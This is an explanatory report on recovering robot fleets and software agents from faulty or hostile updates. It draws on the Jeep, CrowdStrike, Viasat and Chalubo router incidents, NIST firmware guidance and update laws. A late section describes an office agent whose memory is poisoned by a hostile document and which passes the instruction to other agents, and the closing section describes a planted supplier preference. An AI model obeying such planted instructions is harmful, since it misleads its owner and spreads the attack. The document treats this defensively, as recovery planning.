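A trial without faults can still leave room for many faults a day in a large fleet. If 100 robots run for 7 days without a fault, the operator can be about 95% confident that the daily fault rate per robot is below 3/700, or 0.43%. In a fleet of 10,000 robots, that could still mean up to 43 faults a day.

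The last row of the table is the one that matters for a deliberate attack. The hostile code in SolarWinds' Orion stayed dormant for up to two weeks after installation, so a one-week trial would have found nothing. Setting the clocks forward on a few test robots might expose code that waits for a date, but not code that waits for a particular object to come into view. An attacker who controls the update server could also send the trial robots a clean version and the rest a hostile one. To prevent this, the operator should let the other robots install only a file whose hash matches that of the file tested in the trial.

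Staged release also delays repairs. On the first day of a 100-robot trial, 99% of a 10,000-robot fleet still has the flaw the update was meant to fix. If attackers are already using that flaw, a trial of a few hours may be better.

### The Jeep 4xe update

On October 10, 2025, Jeep sent a wireless update to some of its Wrangler 4xe plug-in hybrids. *Jeep Software Update Causes Major Powertrain Glitches in Wrangler 4xe SUVs* describes owners who lost power while driving and others whose cars wouldn't run at all. No attacker was involved. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025), the manufacturer told NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, that the new software could disrupt communication between the car's wireless unit and the computer that controls its hybrid drive. That computer could then restart without warning while the car was being driven.

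The recall covered 24,238 vehicles. On October 14, four days after the release, the regulator told the company that it had received more than 200 complaints. By the next day the company had found 235 of its own records that might concern the fault, all dated October 10 to 14. It knew of no accidents or injuries. It then made a change on its own servers that prevented the loss of power while engineers worked on a permanent repair. *Jeep Issues Emergency Recall for OTA-Bricked Wrangler 4xes* (Hurd, 2025) reported that restoring the previous software fixed the problem, but many owners had already had their cars towed to a dealer.

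The recall report does not mention whether Jeep released the update in stages, but the company's records give a rough idea of how large a trial it would have needed. They contain about one report for every 100 affected vehicles over five days. At that rate, a five-day trial would have had a 63% chance of producing at least one report with 100 cars, and a more than 99% chance with 500. These figures are cautious if many drivers never reported the fault, and cars that automatically reported their restarts would have revealed it sooner.

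Data files need to be released in stages, just as programs do. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty data file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many computers could no longer start properly, so technicians had to repair them by hand. The company had been releasing its main program in stages, but not these files. A robot maker could make the same mistake with maps, settings or model weights.

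### Protection, detection and recovery in NIST's guidance

NIST's main guidance on surviving attacks against firmware is Special Publication 800-193. Regenscheid (2017), in *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, the public draft, set out its three principles, and NIST released the final version in May 2018:

- Protection keeps firmware and the critical data it uses from unauthorised change, for example by verifying updates.
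- Detection finds out when firmware or critical data has changed or become corrupted.
- Recovery restores them to a sound state, either after detection or when an authorised person orders it.

AMI, the firmware supplier whose test key leaked in the PKfail case, describes three levels that a computer can reach:

| Level | Protection | Detection | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | Required | Not required | Not required |
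| Recoverable | Not required | Required | Required |
| Resilient | Required | Required | Required |

A computer reaches a level only if every critical device in it meets that level's requirements. If eleven of a robot's motor controllers are recoverable but a technician would have to replace the twelfth, the robot as a whole is not recoverable. A maker that advertises only signed updates may have reached the first level at best, which gives the owner no assurance about what happens when protection fails.

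The guidance covers PCs, servers and network equipment, though Regenscheid expected it to suit other kinds of system too. OpenPRoT's *Firmware Resiliency* builds on the same three principles. The guidance covers recovery only for firmware and its critical data, so a robot maker has to plan separately for restoring model weights and maps.

The draft covers recovery from a copy stored on the machine and recovery over a network, which fails if the attack has disconnected the machine.

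### Viasat's satellite modems

An attack on the satellite company Viasat in 2022 cut off tens of thousands of modems, many of which Viasat couldn't repair remotely. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) gives this timeline for February 24, the day Russia invaded Ukraine. At about 03:02 UTC, some modems in Ukraine began flooding the network with traffic. While staff were forcing these modems offline, others began to drop off the network. From about 04:15, far more modems across Europe dropped off within 45 minutes.

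The attacker entered through a misconfigured remote-access device and reached the network from which staff managed the modems. From there, the attacker sent legitimate management commands to many modems at once, overwriting data the modems needed to connect. Viasat found no sign that anyone had altered its firmware or used its normal update process, so a signature check on updates would not have helped.

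A modem that can't reach the network can't receive a repair over it. Viasat found that a factory reset would fully restore the modems, and it repaired some over the air. For many others, it decided new hardware was the quickest way to restore service, and by March 30 it had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements. Recovery was difficult partly because Viasat sold through distributors and rarely dealt with users directly.

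The German manufacturer Enercon also lost contact with about 5,800 wind turbines that depended on the modems. The turbines kept generating power, but its staff could no longer monitor them remotely. In May 2022 the EU, the UK and the US blamed Russia for the attack.

An operator can limit how many machines anyone can command in a given period. If a fleet has 40,000 machines and the limit is 1% an hour, an intruder could reach about 400 in the first hour instead of all of them. The limit has to cover management commands as well as updates, and a separate system should enforce it so that an intruder in the management network can't raise it. A real emergency may require a command to the whole fleet, which the operator could allow only with approval from two people.

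### The routers destroyed in 2023

Between October 25 and 27, 2023, hundreds of thousands of home and small-office routers belonging to one American internet provider permanently stopped working. Black Lotus Labs, the research team of the telecoms company Lumen, investigated after seeing complaints from customers whose routers showed a steady red light. Customer support told them to replace the router, although a factory reset fixes most router problems. Public scans showed that 49% of the provider's modems had disappeared from the internet. Lumen did not name the provider, but Mobile Europe's *Threat actors destroyed hundreds of thousands of routers from one service provider* notes that Reuters linked the outage to Windstream.

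The number of routers destroyed is uncertain and may be well below 600,000. IT Brew (2024) reported at the time that more than 600,000 went offline. In June 2024, Black Lotus Labs revised its report to say that ActionTec routers were the main victims and that other models may have disappeared because the provider took protective measures. Its scans showed a drop of about 179,000 internet addresses with ActionTec routers.

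The researchers never found out how the attacker got in, and they did not recover the program that did the damage. They concluded with high confidence that someone had sent a malicious firmware update, because the damage was confined to one provider's network. A manufacturer's faulty update would normally have affected the same models at other providers.

Viasat's modems could return to their factory settings, but these routers apparently had no usable copy of their firmware left. A recovery copy would have helped only if the router's main software couldn't overwrite it. Much of the provider's territory was rural, and Black Lotus Labs warned that some residents may have lost access to emergency services.

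Chalubo, the malware used in the attack, was also running elsewhere. During 30 days in October 2023, the researchers found signs of infection at more than 330,000 internet addresses worldwide. They identified about 45 control panels, and the attackers used only one of them in the destructive attack. Most of the other infected devices presumably went on working, so their owners had little reason to look for malware. Chalubo deleted its files and ran only in memory, so a search of the device's storage would have found nothing. A restart would apparently have removed it, but the device could then have been infected again.

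### Regaining control when malware blocks updates

As Makris warned about Unitree's robots, malware with full control can block new firmware, so recovery has to start from something the malware can't control.

One answer is a timer outside the main processor. In 2019 researchers at Microsoft and several universities and institutes described a design of this kind, called Cider. In a warehouse robot, it could work like this:

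1. The timer counts down from 24 hours. Only a message signed by the operator's server can extend it.
2. If the operator suspects an infection, the server stops sending these messages. Malware can block real messages but can't forge new ones.
3. When the time runs out, the timer forces a restart.
4. A small protected program runs first, contacts the server and installs clean firmware before any other software starts.

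The operator then regains control within a day, whatever the malware does. But a network failure longer than 24 hours would also restart the fleet, and a thief who stole the server's key could keep infected robots running. The robot must also come to a safe stop before the restart, which is difficult for a walking humanoid.

A robot restored with clean firmware may be reinfected within minutes if that firmware still has the original flaw. The operator should fix the flaw first, or keep restored robots on an isolated network until a fix exists. Only about half of the known robot flaws have a confirmed fix, so the wait could be long, and very old devices may never get one. After a court-authorised operation against hijacked home routers, the US Justice Department advised users to install the latest firmware and to check whether their model was old enough to need replacing.

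### Replacing keys and passwords

If the attacker may have copied a signing key, cleaning the robots isn't enough. The maker has to work in roughly this order:

1. Disconnect the build and signing computers and rebuild them from trusted copies.
2. Use the offline root keys to withdraw the stolen key and approve a new one.
3. Release clean firmware under the new key, and raise the minimum version so that robots refuse the hostile release.
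4. Replace the passwords, tokens and certificates on the robots, because the attacker may have copied those too.
5. Record which robots have confirmed all these changes.

Doing the second step before the first could give the new key to the same intruder. The fifth step matters because some robots will be switched off or in storage. If 3% of a 1,000-robot fleet is offline, 30 robots still trust the stolen key, and any of them could accept a hostile update when somebody switches it on. The operator can restrict returning robots to the update server until they have the new key.

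Customised robots may each need a different repair. Chen and colleagues propose a system that reuses combinations of modules it has already built. In a test with 30,000 customised requests, the system cut the devices' downtime to about a sixth of what it was with a conventional package manager. The test did not involve repairing a real fleet under attack.

### Restoring a software agent

An agent is easier to reset than a router because most of its state is ordinary files. The hard part is deciding which files and accounts to trust. Suppose an office agent read a hostile document on March 12 and its owner noticed on March 26:

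- **Permissions.** The owner first stops the agent, including its scheduled tasks, and cancels its passwords and tokens. A stolen token keeps working after the agent itself is clean. The new ones should grant only what a saved list of approved permissions allows, because the agent may have gained others in the meantime.
- **Memory.** The owner restores the copy from March 11. This also removes 15 days of genuine notes, which the owner can review and add back. If the company keeps copies for only ten days, the oldest one already contains the hostile note.
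- **Skills and instructions.** The owner deletes all installed skills with their data folders, then reinstalls approved versions whose hashes match a saved list. The standing instructions should come from a copy that the agent had no permission to edit.

If every note carried a label showing where it came from, the owner could delete everything derived from the hostile document and keep the rest. The agent often copies or summarises notes, so the labels would have to carry over to the new versions.

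Restoring these files doesn't undo what the agent did over those two weeks. It may have sent emails, changed shared documents or passed the hostile instruction to other agents, whose memories then need checking too. The owner also can't restore the old model if its provider has replaced it since March 11. Running a set of saved tasks and comparing the results with old ones would give some assurance, but this can miss hidden triggers, just as tests on robots can.

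### Legal duties on updates

Three sets of rules now require some makers to provide secure updates or report attacks:

| Law | In force | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting since September 11, 2026; most other duties from December 11, 2027 | Report attacks; later, also provide security updates | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
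| UN Regulation 156 | In the EU, for new vehicle types since July 2022 and all new vehicles since July 2024 | Protect updates, record software versions, inform the user and handle failed updates safely | Loss of approval to sell the model; EU law also allows fines of up to €30,000 per vehicle |
| US Section 524B, on medical devices | For applications since March 29, 2023 | Plan for finding flaws, provide updates and list software components | Refusal of the device; fines of up to $15,000 per violation and $1 million per proceeding, before inflation adjustments |

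The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers most hardware and software that can connect to another device or a network. Its reporting duty applies to products already on the market, including robots that customers bought years ago. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* guidance gives makers 24 hours for an early warning and 72 hours for a full notification. A final report on an exploited vulnerability is due within 14 days after a fix becomes available, and one on a severe incident is due within a month. Markovic (2026) reported in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* that the EU's website for these notifications was running.

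A maker must report a flaw only when a malicious actor is known to be exploiting it, according to ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026). A takeover that researchers demonstrate on their own robot doesn't trigger this duty, so most of the robot flaws made public so far are excluded. A break-in at a maker's update server would probably count as a severe incident. The law requires makers to notify both the authorities and affected users.

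Springlex's *Article 64 Penalties*, a copy of that part of the law, gives the €15 million figure. Under the law's timetable, this article applies only from December 2027, the same date that NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* lists for the product rules. Makers already have to report, but the law's fines for failing to do so have not yet taken effect.

UN Regulation 156 requires vehicles to return to the previous software, or reach a safe state, after a wireless update fails or stops halfway. The Jeep update failed differently, since it installed successfully and then caused a fault. The US also doesn't apply the regulation, so the case fell under American recall law.

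The US medical rule requires makers to fix known unacceptable flaws on a regular schedule, and critical ones as soon as possible. It applies when a maker asks the Food and Drug Administration to clear or approve a connected device, so it does not cover a surgical robot cleared in 2021 unless a later change requires a new application.

### Robots and agents that these laws leave out

According to the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu, the EU law leaves out products that existing laws on medical devices, motor vehicles or civil aviation already cover. It also excludes products made only for defence or national security. The result differs a good deal between machines:

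| Machine or program | Sold in the EU | Sold in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robot or household humanoid | Cyber Resilience Act | None of the three |
| Self-driving car | UN Regulation 156 | None of the three, though recall law applies |
| Surgical robot | Separate EU medical device law | Section 524B, if the application is recent enough |
| Hospital delivery robot | Cyber Resilience Act | None of the three, unless it counts as a medical device |
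| Robot built only for the military | None of the three | None of the three |
| Commercial agent installed on a computer | Cyber Resilience Act | None of the three |
| Agent used only through a website | Probably none of the three | None of the three |

The Cyber Resilience Act covers a cloud service if a product's maker provides it and the product needs it to work. This should include the servers behind a companion robot, but probably not an agent that customers use only through a browser. The law also excludes free software that its developers don't supply commercially, which includes many skills. Anyone can publish a skill under an invented name, so the authorities can't identify whom to fine.

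None of the three laws has specific rules for an agent's memory. If a hostile document makes a commercial agent store a false preference, the EU's definition of a vulnerability may cover the weakness that allowed it. The maker would still have to learn that somebody was exploiting it, and a user whose agent slightly favours one supplier may never notice anything to report.
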